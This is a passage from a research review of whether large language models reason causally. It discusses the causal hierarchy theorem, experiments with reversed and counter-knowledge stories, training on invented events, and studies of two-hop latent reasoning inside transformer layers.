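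The popcorn problem is an instance of a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, presented in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020). The hierarchy has three layers of questions. The lowest is about seeing, such as how likely people are to cry given that they ate popcorn. The middle is about doing, such as how likely they are to cry if we hand out popcorn. The highest is about imagining, such as whether someone who ate popcorn and cried would have cried without it. The theorem states that for almost every system of causes, answers from a lower layer don't determine the answers in a higher one. More lower-layer data or computing power doesn't change this.

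In one of their examples, patients who took an invented drug had a survival rate 43 percentage points higher than those who didn't. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug looked good because doctors had been choosing the patients it would help. The example also includes a question from the highest layer, which is how many of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. The answer is about 2%, but no experiment could reveal it, because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

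The question in Sam's story, whether the box would have been empty if the thief had stayed away, is of that last kind. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) extends the theorem to neural networks, showing that for almost any system of causes, some network matches all the observations perfectly and still gives wrong answers about interventions.

The theorem shows that observations alone can't guarantee that a learner gets causes right, though it still might. Correct causal assumptions can provide that guarantee, as Weber's graph did. But they aren't enough by themselves either, according to *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025). A model that correctly represents smoking as a cause of cancer still can't work out how many cases a ban would prevent if it has the wrong figure for how many people smoke.

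### When the text states the causes

The theorem applies to data like the popcorn counts, which record only what happened. But writers also state causes outright, as in "the movie made her cry". Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a loophole in the theorem. Their example is altitude, which affects temperature. A researcher could measure both in many places and try to infer from the numbers which one affects the other. A language model can read on Wikipedia that higher places are colder. Its training data then includes the causal assumption that would otherwise have to come from outside the data.

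Zečević and colleagues conclude that models repeat causal facts without being able to reason about them. They conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training text and repeating it lowered the loss. They admit that most of this is very hard to check, since a proof would have to trace the facts in the training data. They could test only whether models answer correctly.

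One paper's test had 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with up to ten events in a chain. GPT-3, from 2020, got 45% right, and 100% when given worked examples that spelled out the steps. Gains on this test don't necessarily show that written reasoning helps, because always answering yes would score 75%, and two other models improved largely by doing that. GPT-4 got everything right without examples, but the questions may have been in its training data, since an earlier version of the paper was online before OpenAI trained the model.

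GPT-4's answers to a later set of 15 questions are harder to explain as recitation. Six of the questions used chains of imaginary things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 got all six right without written reasoning. It couldn't have read what these things cause, so it must have used the links in the question. Its two errors came on questions about real events, such as melting poles and rising seas, where it brought in outside knowledge. Zečević and colleagues could reply that it had learned the form of the argument from text, just as it learned about altitude. But applying a general rule to unfamiliar events is a good part of what people mean by causal reasoning. Six yes-or-no questions are too few to show how widely GPT-4 can do this.

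Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument from philosophy in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* A person who sees smoke infers a fire, whereas a model that reads "smoke" predicts "fire" because the words often appear together as cause and effect. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model's explanations look like abduction, or inference to the best explanation, because people who were reasoning wrote the training text. They concede that these word statistics are often good enough to mimic human causal reasoning, but they expect problems in unusual cases, where the common explanation is wrong, and in cases where nobody knows the answer. A model will tend to offer an explanation anyway, because explanations usually follow such questions.

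They also argue that hidden reasoning changes nothing fundamental, since GPT-5.1 produces it token by token like any other text. Wang and colleagues similarly call written reasoning correlational because each step is a prediction from the text before it. Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave open what computation the model uses to choose each token. The argument about rain and wet ground has the same gap.

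Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT models did well on everyday causal questions (reported in Xun 2026, *Evidence-Type Competition*). One such test uses the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of quantities such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to say which affects the other. Models score highly when given only the names of the quantities, without the measurements. Zečević and colleagues reply that the people who compiled the pairs don't guarantee the answers. One pair, for example, is the week of measurement and the protein in a cow's milk. They add that knowing an answer is different from understanding it.

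*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives the best argument for taking such knowledge seriously. Scientific writing contains many reports of what happens to one thing when somebody changes another, and its wording follows real causes because the writers understood them. A model trained on it therefore has secondhand access to the results of interventions, which the popcorn counts cannot provide.

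The two sides disagree more about what to call models' abilities than about what those abilities are. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) compared models to a combination of experts in many fields, who can answer questions from existing knowledge but not discover anything new. A review in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes the same split between known causes and new ones inferred from statistics. Sam's story falls between the two, because the model doesn't have to discover a new law but does have to apply familiar causal links to particular events and check that they are consistent with each other.

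A model that has causal knowledge may not use it. Xun trained small models, with about 26 million weights, on records from artificial worlds where correlation and cause point in opposite directions, as they did with the drug. Each prompt contained four records and a question about what would happen to one quantity if another were set to a given value. Raising the share of training questions about interventions from none to all did not teach the models the right direction. When the prompt contained only passive observations, even a model trained entirely on such questions got the direction right in only 7 of 50 worlds and reversed it in 29. A model whose prompts contained only the results of interventions got the direction right in 41 worlds and reversed it in 4.

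A third model, whose prompts mixed both kinds of record, got 18 right and reversed 19. When Xun removed the passive observations from its prompts, without further training, it got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. It had learned to use interventions but followed the correlation when the prompt contained one. These models were given columns of numbers rather than stories, so the result may not carry over to large language models. If it does, a model that answers a question about a story wrongly may still have the knowledge to answer it correctly.

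### How errors add up

Even a model that understands single links well can fail on a chain of them. Suppose it gets each link right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting all n links right is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 81% for four links, the number Kim counted in Sam's story, and about 60% for ten.

Errors are rarely independent. If a model gets 95% of links right and all its mistakes fall on the same few confusing stories, it gets 95% of chains right, however long they are. If no two mistakes fall on the same story, it gets 80% of four-link chains and 50% of ten-link chains right, so the independent case is close to the worst one. More realistically, some stories are probably harder than others. If the model never errs on half the stories and gets 90% of links right on the other half, its average per link is still 95%, but it gets 83% of four-link chains and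 67% of ten-link chains right.

The simple formula can be wrong for several other reasons. A model can guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question after making a mistake earlier in the chain. If it got 60% of ten-link chains right and guessed on the rest, it would score 80%. Links can also support each other, as when the box on Sam's doorstep shows that he must have had the money. On the other hand, accuracy per link may fall as the text gets longer and the model's attention is spread over more events. At 90% per link, only 35% of ten-link chains come out right. A decline in accuracy with length is therefore consistent with compounding errors, but proving that they cause it would require measuring accuracy on single links separately.

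### How many steps fit in the network

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can collect information from earlier positions and process it. When one lookup depends on the result of another, the first must happen in an earlier layer. A longer story has more links to follow, but the number of layers stays the same.

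Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyze the limits of transformers that answer immediately. Earlier work had shown that such transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however large the input grows. Deciding whether a path of arrows leads from one point of a graph to another is thought to lie outside this class. On a causal graph, this means deciding whether one event led to a distant one. The claim that this problem lies outside TC⁰ depends on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers that answer immediately within TC⁰.

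Written reasoning lifts the limit because each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much writing is needed for an input of n tokens. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of n, transformers gain little and still can't find paths through graphs. With about n steps, they can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and keeps track of which of a fixed set of states it is in. With about n² steps, they can find paths through graphs. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of n.

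The number of sequential steps matters, and writing out reasoning is only one way to get more of them. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run through the same layers repeatedly before answering. These can do any fixed computation that written reasoning can, in the same number of rounds. Simply adding layers can require a very deep model. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a result that, without written steps, some step-by-step problems need a number of layers proportional to their length.

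None of this explains a failure on a story as short as Sam's. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and they don't give the length at which a particular model has too few layers. That length could be considerable, because each layer could double the number of links covered. One layer could combine "A caused B" with "B caused C" while also combining "C caused D" with "D caused E", and the next could join the results. Three layers could therefore span eight links.

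The theorems also assume ideal weights, which training may never find. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 study by Dziri and colleagues in which GPT-4 got worse as problems required deeper computation. Models often fail to combine even two stored facts without writing out the steps, although two steps should fit easily within their layers. Writing out steps relieves the shortage of layers, but each step can introduce a mistake, so errors may compound over a long chain.

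### What the experiments should find

These explanations predict different patterns of failure, which the table sets out.

| Explanation | Accuracy should fall | Accuracy should hold up |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes co-occurrence for cause | when a story tells effects before causes, or when one cause has two effects | when events appear in their usual order |
| The model recites stored causes | when a story invents events or contradicts common knowledge | when the story is familiar but newly worded |
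| Errors compound | gradually with every extra link, even with written reasoning | when the model can check and correct each link |
| The network runs out of layers | beyond some number of links, when the model answers immediately | when the model writes out its steps |

Compounding errors and a shortage of layers would both lower scores on longer chains, so a decline with length doesn't show which is responsible. Comparing scores with and without written reasoning can separate them. If the model has too few layers, writing the steps down should remove most of the decline, and models with more layers should handle longer chains without writing the steps down. If errors compound, the score on a chain should roughly match the score predicted from its single links. A fair test also has to keep the number of words constant.

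Co-occurrence and recitation are also easy to confuse, because common causes come with common word patterns. A model couldn't rely on either in a story about Quabs told in reverse order, so it would have to use the links stated in the story to get the chain right.

Training on ordinary text gives a model little reward for naming Clara, because her name is one word among thousands. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes its reasoning and an answer, and gets a reward only if a program or answer key confirms the answer, so the whole reward depends on her name. If weak pressure from the loss is a large part of the problem, this kind of training should improve causal answers more than further training on ordinary text does. It should also help with stories unlike those in the training, unless the model finds a new shortcut to the right answer.

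## Experiments on stories whose causal chain is known

Each story in ART consists of a beginning, an end and a sentence that a crowd worker thought could connect them, with no specified causal chain. When a model gets one wrong, it is hard to tell whether it followed the order of the telling, repeated something it had learned or lost track of the chain. Yamin and colleagues instead chose the chain first, had a language model write a story from it, and then asked models what caused what. This let them tell a story's events in reverse order, or make the story contradict common knowledge, and still know the correct answers.

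### From a chain to a story

The team had a model generate 100 to 1,000 different events at a time. A program picked a few at random and arranged them in a chain, and the model wrote one sentence for each link. The team told it to name both events and make clear that the later one would not have happened without the earlier one, which is the test that Lewis's theory starts from. This produced about 2,500 stories that, unlike Sam's, state every link and so leave no missing events to infer.

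A model could still write a muddled story. To check for this, some of the researchers read a random sample of 100 stories without having seen the causal chains and tried to work them out. They found the one correct order 98% of the time. Readers from outside the team might do a little worse, but the score is high enough to rule out unclear stories as the main reason for a model's mistakes.

For each chain, a program drew ten pairs of events, and the team asked the model in five ways whether one event caused the other, directly or indirectly. The simplest prompt contained the story and the question. Another also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another added three short worked examples. In the other two methods, the model wrote out the causal graph of the whole story. In one, a program then looked up the answer in the graph, and in the other, the model answered the question itself using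 the story and its graph.

The team tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. All three date from 2024 and lack the long hidden reasoning of newer models. The main results are for GPT-4o. For the invented stories, the paper shows these results in graphs without exact figures.

### Reversed stories

One reversed story opens with a charity fundraiser and works back through a wine tasting to an art exhibition. A forward version would start with the exhibition and state the same causes.

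GPT-4o did very well on stories told in causal order and much worse on stories told in reverse, where it often mistook the first event mentioned for the cause. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples made little difference, even though one of the examples was a reversed story, in which oxygen increases because plants grow, and plants grow because of rain.

Ordinary text gives models some reason to rely on the order in which events are mentioned. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 40 familiar causes and effects, such as smoking and lung cancer. When both members of a pair appeared within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77% of the time, so guessing that the first event mentioned is the cause would be useful but unreliable.

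*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related argument using a sentence about rain, a school closure, a missed day of school and learning a programming language at home. The order of the words can suggest causal links that don't exist. A model can still get the links right if its training data describes the same facts in different words, so errors should be most common when the events are unfamiliar and the order is misleading. The reversed stories, which join randomly chosen events, meet both conditions.

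Models also have trouble with causal direction when there is no story. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) swapped the cause and effect in pairs of events and tested whether models still classified the pairs as causal. They did so for about half of the swapped pairs. Some of these answers are correct, because some pairs can run both ways. For example, warming melts ice, and the loss of ice causes more warming.

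### Stories that contradict common knowledge

To test how models use stored knowledge, the team asked a model for pairs in which an event has the opposite of its usual effect, such as cancer and a longer life. A program put the first event of each pair in the first half of a chain and its partner in the second half. In the story about the stressful job, the job was paired with increased happiness, and lack of sleep with improved cognitive function. The story ends with the woman's happiness sharpening her mind. The team wrote all of these stories in the forward order, so a misleading order could not explain any errors.

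GPT-4o generally answered the causal questions correctly only when the story matched its stored knowledge. Its good scores on those stories are weak evidence of careful reading, since it could have answered many of the questions without the story.

The prompt's wording might explain some of the errors. The model was given the story "as context" and asked whether one event caused the other, but it was not told to set aside what it knew. In a later test, however, GPT-4o was asked what was true "according to the hypothetical narrative" and still often answered from stored knowledge.

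### Longer stories, forks and colliders

Accuracy on the reversed and the contradictory stories fell further as the chains got longer. Yamin and colleagues take this to mean that models rely more on shortcuts when a story is long. GPT-4o's high scores on forward stories don't show that it can follow a long chain, because the order-of-mention shortcut works on a forward chain of any length.

The team also built graphs with at least one fork and one collider and joined the remaining events in a chain. GPT-4o's accuracy was only slightly lower on these graphs than on simple chains. If models confuse co-occurrence with cause, they should do badly on forks, where two effects of one cause tend to appear together. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the questions were about random pairs of events, so only some can have been about two effects of the same cause.

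Results on another kind of controlled story suggest that models have trouble with early causes. The stories in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) end with an event such as a sudden loud noise and contain two possible causes. People are more likely to blame the earlier one if the text describes it as still going on ("he was moving a shelf") than as finished ("he moved a shelf"). Larger models came closer to people's answers when the earlier event was still going on. When it was finished, models blamed it less often than people did. One explanation in the paper is that models lose track of the earlier event by the end of the story.

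### Reading the answer off a graph

GPT-4o did much better when it had to write out the whole causal order and a program read the answer from it. For example, if the model's chain ran from exhibition to tasting to fundraiser, the program's answer to whether the exhibition caused the fundraiser was yes. With this method, GPT-4o did as well on reversed stories as on forward ones, and about as well on stories that contradicted common knowledge as on those that agreed with it. Accuracy also stayed high for longer stories.

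GPT-4o could find the causal order in stories even when it answered questions about them wrongly. Its direct answers to reversed stories often disagreed with the graphs it had drawn from the same text. Its ability to find the order suggests that it could do more than repeat memorized causes, since the chains linked random events and some contradicted common knowledge.

The team then showed GPT-4o its own graph together with the story and asked again about each pair of events. They told it that every event in the list was a cause of every later event, so it only had to check which of the two came first. On reversed stories, the gain from drawing the graph disappeared.

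Yamin and colleagues suggest that drawing a graph forces the model to consider the whole story, and that seeing the story again lets it fall back on the shortcut, though they say they have not proved this. Their two conditions also differ in that the model had to answer yes or no when it saw the story again, but not when the program read the graph. Giving the model only the graph and asking the same question would show which change hurt its performance.

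*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives some evidence that the yes-or-no answer is part of the problem. The paper compares a model's answers with its hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. When the evidence in the prompt went against common sense, the hidden states still matched the direction the evidence supported, but the yes-or-no answer was weak or misleading. This pattern in the hidden states did not work as a switch for the final answer, and its presence doesn't show that the model was using the information.

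### Sentences from real web pages

Invented stories can isolate a weakness, but they can't show how often it matters in ordinary text, where few writers give each link one sentence and tell everything in exactly reverse order. Yamin and colleagues therefore built chains from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from web pages. In one such chain, fatigue leads to accidents, which lead to injury. GPT-4o wrote one set of stories, with a sentence or two for each link, and the other set used sentences from the web pages.

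The team also asked GPT-4o, without giving it a story, whether each cause typically had the effect in question. Its answer conflicted with the chain in about 39% of the pairs. For example, one chain leads from streambank erosion to higher prices, although erosion doesn't typically raise prices. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Stories | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Read off the graph |
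|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sentences, forward, no conflict | 97.9 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o's sentences, forward, conflict | 65.5 | 80.5 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o's sentences, reversed, no conflict | 95.9 | 96.5 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o's sentences, reversed, conflict | 45.6 | 67.8 | 84.3 |
| Web sentences, forward, no conflict | 95.5 | 96.1 | 87.7 |
| Web sentences, forward, conflict | 48.0 | 59.6 | 85.7 |
| Web sentences, reversed, no conflict | 92.4 | 91.6 | 57.9 |
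| Web sentences, reversed, conflict | 27.4 | 49.4 | 53.1 |

The two shortcuts compound each other. Reversing the story lowered GPT-4o's score on the plain question by only two or three points when stored knowledge gave the right answer, but by about 20 points when it gave the wrong one.

Step-by-step reasoning helped in this test, though, as the paper says, it does not eliminate the failures. It closed between a quarter and a half of the gap between the conflicting pairs and the others. When GPT-4o still got a conflicting pair wrong, it used outside knowledge in its written steps to justify the answer. Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing from writing out its steps. On conflicting pairs in the stories with model-written sentences, it scored 61.4% without the steps and 57.9% with them.

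The graph method looks worse here than on the invented stories. GPT-4o's graphs of the reversed web stories were barely more accurate than a random ordering of the events, which would get half the pairs right. If 39% of the pairs in those stories conflict with stored knowledge, GPT-4o would get about 67% right overall with the plain question, 75% with step-by-step reasoning and 56% from its graph.

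The stories cause some of the failures. One story uses web sentences in reverse order to present a chain from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger. It starts with a serial bully whose anger comes from rejection, continues with what reads like an advertisement for loans, and ends with a lender turning down an applicant who went bankrupt. A sensible reader would not conclude that bankruptcy made the bully angry. The check in which people recovered 98% of the chains used the invented stories, not the ones made from web sentences.

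The instructions for drawing the graph also made conflicts easier to handle. GPT-4o had to put every event into a single chain, so it could not leave out a doubtful link. One chain goes from higher prices to reduced demand to lower prices. A careful person might hesitate to say that higher prices cause lower prices but would have no trouble putting the three events in order, and the program would count that order as a yes. In all the conflicting pairs, the story's answer is yes and the model's stored answer is no, so part of the graph's advantage on those pairs must come from preventing the model from answering no.

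### Training a model on invented events

Joshi and colleagues studied how models learn about events from training rather than from a story in a prompt. They invented 100 meaningless events, named event1 to event100, and linked them in a causal graph. From the graph they generated tens of thousands of short passages with sentences such as "event40 happened before event28". A cause never came after its effect in these passages, but the passages did not state any causes. The team then fine-tuned Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, on the passages.

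The test compared the probabilities the model assigned to three statements about a pair of events: that the earlier one caused the later one, that the later one caused the earlier one, and that there was no link. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

One copy of the model was trained only on sentences that mentioned the earlier event first. When the test statements also put the cause first, as in "event40 can cause event28", this copy chose the right direction for 92.6% of the pairs. When they put the effect first, as in the equivalent "event28 can be caused by event40", it chose the right direction for only 1.9%. It usually chose the statement that began with the earlier event, even when that made the earlier event the effect. Another copy, trained only on sentences such as "event28 happened after event40", scored 0% on cause-first statements and 100% on effect-first statements.

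Statements with no causal meaning, such as one saying that two events were related, gave almost the same result, 98.1% against 0.9%. The scoring helps explain this, because every test statement ended with an event's number and the score was the probability of that number given the words before it. A copy that had learned only that 28 tends to come after 40 would score the same way. Next-token training had taught it the order of the words, and the causal test measured only that.

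Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters behaved like the 7-billion-parameter model, so increasing the size did not help. The model relied much less on the order in which events were mentioned when 10% of the training sentences reversed that order.

### The post hoc fallacy

When the order of mention was mixed, the model had to use the meaning of "before" and "after". It ruled out the later event as a cause of the earlier one for 76.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But it also tended to conclude that the earlier event had caused the later one, which is the post hoc fallacy that people commit too.

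All three sizes of Llama 2 made the mistake more often than chance, and larger models made it more often than smaller ones. In a version of the test where the only options were that the earlier event did or did not cause the later one, the smallest model chose "did" 71.3% of the time.

According to the hidden graph, the earlier event was the cause in all the test pairs. The model's conclusion was a mistake only because time order alone did not support it, and the options did not include "can't tell". Joshi and colleagues corrected the mistake by adding explicit statements to the training passages that some events cause others and some don't. On pairs without any such statement, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than it chose the cause. The extra training made the model more cautious, but since every test pair was truly causal, the result can't show that the model got better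 at distinguishing causes from events that merely came first.

The model did worst on counterfactual evidence, the kind closest to the definition of a causal link. These passages stated, in question-and-answer form, that if one event had not happened, another event with no other causes would not have happened either. The model inferred the causal link for only 28.7% of these pairs, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the larger models did no better than chance. By contrast, when passages stated that two events took place in different locations, the model correctly inferred no causal link 84.5% of the time.

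Because the events are only numbered, the model cannot rely on stored knowledge about them. Dettki and colleagues took the same precaution in some of their questions by replacing meaningful names with random strings. However, no real text consists of passages about event40, and a model might learn more from events with some content. The 36,000 fine-tuning passages are also a tiny part of what a large model learns from, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about models trained from the start on trillions of words.

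Newer models have also inferred causes from poor evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They wrote lists of patients in which a drug made no difference to recovery, and asked the models to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 0, but all three models showed a strong bias toward seeing an effect.

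In another task, the models read about a superstition, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. In one believer's story, the bad luck came before the mirror broke, and another's included a more ordinary cause. The models then rated how likely the bad luck was, given the broken mirror. Carro and colleagues report a strong bias here too, but bad luck can follow a broken mirror by coincidence, so a rating above zero is not necessarily a mistake. The drug test is better evidence because its question was about the drug's effect.

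In their headline test, the models wrote news headlines for 1,000 abstracts about spurious correlations, such as one between the number of psychology degrees and the popularity of the name Benny. When they played a journalist, Claude claimed or suggested a cause in 17.5% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and GPT-4o-mini in 35.4%. For comparison, an earlier study found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. Since the correlations were absurd, some of the causal headlines may have been jokes.

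### Models from 2026

The strongest evidence on both shortcuts comes from models at least two years old, but two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem with stored knowledge persists in newer models. *Causal Tongue-Tie* found a mismatch between models' hidden states and their answers. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on 40 cases of real policies whose effects peer-reviewed research had studied. Models could use causal knowledge but failed when they had to override an intuitive expectation. The paper attributes these failures to the first step of the written reasoning, where the model starts from its intuition and the later steps build on it. That matches the way GPT-4o justified its wrong answers to the CauseNet stories.

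The story about the stressful job shows that synthetic tests can reveal this failure if the stories are deliberately written to defy expectation, although *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* argues that they can't. Real policies still have an advantage, because the surprising answer is true and the research may even be in the model's training data. In the invented story, a model that rejects the premise that lost sleep makes people cheerful is at least right about the real world.

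*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could work out how the events of a story related in time, but not what caused them. The models included GPT-6-Luna from OpenAI and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All but one had a reasoning mode, which the team set to medium effort. The team wrote 360 stories, mostly fictional personal narratives set in Bangladesh, and listed the events of each one. The models had to fill in a grid showing how every event related in time to every other, with 13 options such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". In about a quarter of the pairs in which one event came before the other, the story told the later event first.

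Flashbacks were difficult for the models. DeepSeek's model answered more than 90% of before-and-after questions correctly when either the story or the list of events had the pair in the right order. When both put the later event first, it answered 73.9% correctly and GPT-6-Luna answered 71.1%. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite relied heavily on the list. Its accuracy fell to 37.5% when only the list was in the wrong order and to 23.2% when the story was too. About three quarters of these three models' wrong answers on reversed pairs followed the order of the narration.

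These figures cover only usable answers. Many grids had rows with one symbol too many or too few, which the scoring program discarded. By this count, 40% of the answers from DeepSeek's model were missing, mostly in stories with many events. According to one of the paper's statistical analyses, GPT-6-Luna's drop on flashbacks could be due to chance. Stronger models than these five were available, and the experiment cost less than nine dollars to run.

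Sakhawat's test resembles the graph method because the models had to lay out every relation in the story at once. Doing so kept reversed order from hurting GPT-4o on the invented stories, but it did not keep flashbacks from hurting the 2026 models. The wording may be part of the reason. The story about the fundraiser states that one event was the result of another, while a flashback may signal the order of events only with a verb tense, as in "he had already paid". Wu and colleagues found that models identify causes better when the text contains explicit causal words, so a reversed story without such words would be a harder test of causal reading than the ones GPT-4o failed.

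## Joining several links: two-hop questions and longer chains

Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-4o got worse on reversed and contradictory stories as the stories got longer. Those stories also contained a shortcut that led to the wrong answer, so length was not the only difficulty. Other researchers have tested whether models can join links when the wording isn't misleading. Most of their questions are about people, dates or made-up rules, so a good score doesn't show that a model understands causes. But a model that can't join two plain facts will probably struggle with a chain of events too.

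A model can get the links from its stored knowledge or from the prompt, and an event chain usually needs both. In Sam's story, the prompt supplies the wish, the empty box and the despair. The model has to recall that computers cost money, that sellers ship them in boxes and that thieves take parcels from porches, and then connect these facts to the events in the prompt. If it fails, it may have failed to recall a link, or recalled them all without joining them. Researchers separate these problems by testing recalled links and stated links in different experiments.

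### Knowing two facts without joining them

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, but the prompt names neither person. Lennon links the two facts, and the papers call him the bridge entity.

If the model can write "John Lennon" first, it only has to name his spouse. Otherwise it must do both lookups inside the network, one after the other.

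Models often answer questions about two separate facts correctly but give a wrong answer to a question that combines them. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. It tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops and on each fact separately. The table gives the percentage of full questions each model got right, counting only those for which it got every separate fact right.

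| Hops | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 59 |
| 3 | 27 | 41 |
| 4 | 19 | 41 |

Gaps in stored knowledge can't explain these failures. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fact may be harder to recall inside a long question than on its own. The scores don't fall as fast as they would if every extra hop had the same chance of failure. If Llama 3 succeeded at each join 59% of the time, it would get 35% of three-hop questions and 21% of four-hop questions right. It got 41% of each right, though the three-hop and four-hop questions were about different facts.

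A right answer doesn't prove that the model joined the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Many texts mention both the actress and the United States, so a model could answer correctly without knowing when she was born. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Biran and colleagues instead dropped the question about "Imagine" for any model that also answered "Yoko Ono" to the shortened prompts "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is".

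Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two hops inside Llama 2. One of their prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which requires identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder. To test whether the model found the singer, they compared this prompt with one about another song, such as "Thriller". The hidden states leaned more toward Wonder's name in the "Superstition" version about 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. To test whether the model used the singer, they altered the hidden states to strengthen Wonder's name. In 60% of cases, this brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance.

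Larger versions of Llama 2 found the singer more often but were no better at using the result. The evidence also varied a lot by type of question. For up to 23% of the 52 types, the model seemed to take both steps more than 80% of the time. These tests measure only whether a score moved in the right direction, however slightly. They are evidence that a route from song to singer to mother exists, but they don't measure how often it produces a correct answer.

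In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out shortcuts by teaching Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o invented facts. The models answered two-hop questions about these facts well when they wrote out their steps. Without written steps, they failed to combine two invented facts, although they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

### Where the second lookup fails

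Biran and colleagues traced the lookups through six open models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. They read the hidden states with a method called Patchscopes. For the question about "Imagine", they would copy the hidden state at the song's title from one layer and paste it into a different prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation". If the model then described John Lennon, the hidden state contained information about him.

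They found the middle fact this way in 41% to 78% of questions, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. It usually appeared in the early layers, at the last word of the phrase that described it. The final answer appeared later, at the last word of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the middle fact first appeared at about layer 9 and the answer at about layer 14 when the model answered correctly. When it answered incorrectly despite knowing both facts, the middle fact and the answer first appeared at about layers 12 and 17, if they appeared at all.

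Biran and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in what each layer can do. Early layers can look up who performed a song, but by the time the model has found Lennon, the layers that could look up his wife may already have run. However, in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the middle fact, such as Lennon's name, appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

To test their explanation, Biran and colleagues ran the prompt again and pasted a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the early layers processed the information a second time. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. These figures are generous, because a model with 32 layers offers almost 500 choices and some of the right answers may have been luck. The researchers don't propose this as a practical fix, since nobody would know in advance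 which layers to choose.

Biran and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model may fail at two lookups, even though they should fit easily into 32 layers. The model may find the middle fact too late to have enough layers left for the second lookup, or its later layers may lack the knowledge that the second lookup needs.

Zhang and colleagues offer a reason they might lack it. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions that drew on 95% of those facts. The model learned the other 5%, which I will call the isolated facts, only on their own.

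The model could join facts in new combinations, even when the question started with an isolated fact. It almost always failed when the question ended with one, although it had learned that fact perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to how the model learns single facts. When it learns that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. The upper layers learn to look up a fact from an intermediate result, such as Lennon's spouse from "Lennon", only if that fact appears as the second step of a training question.

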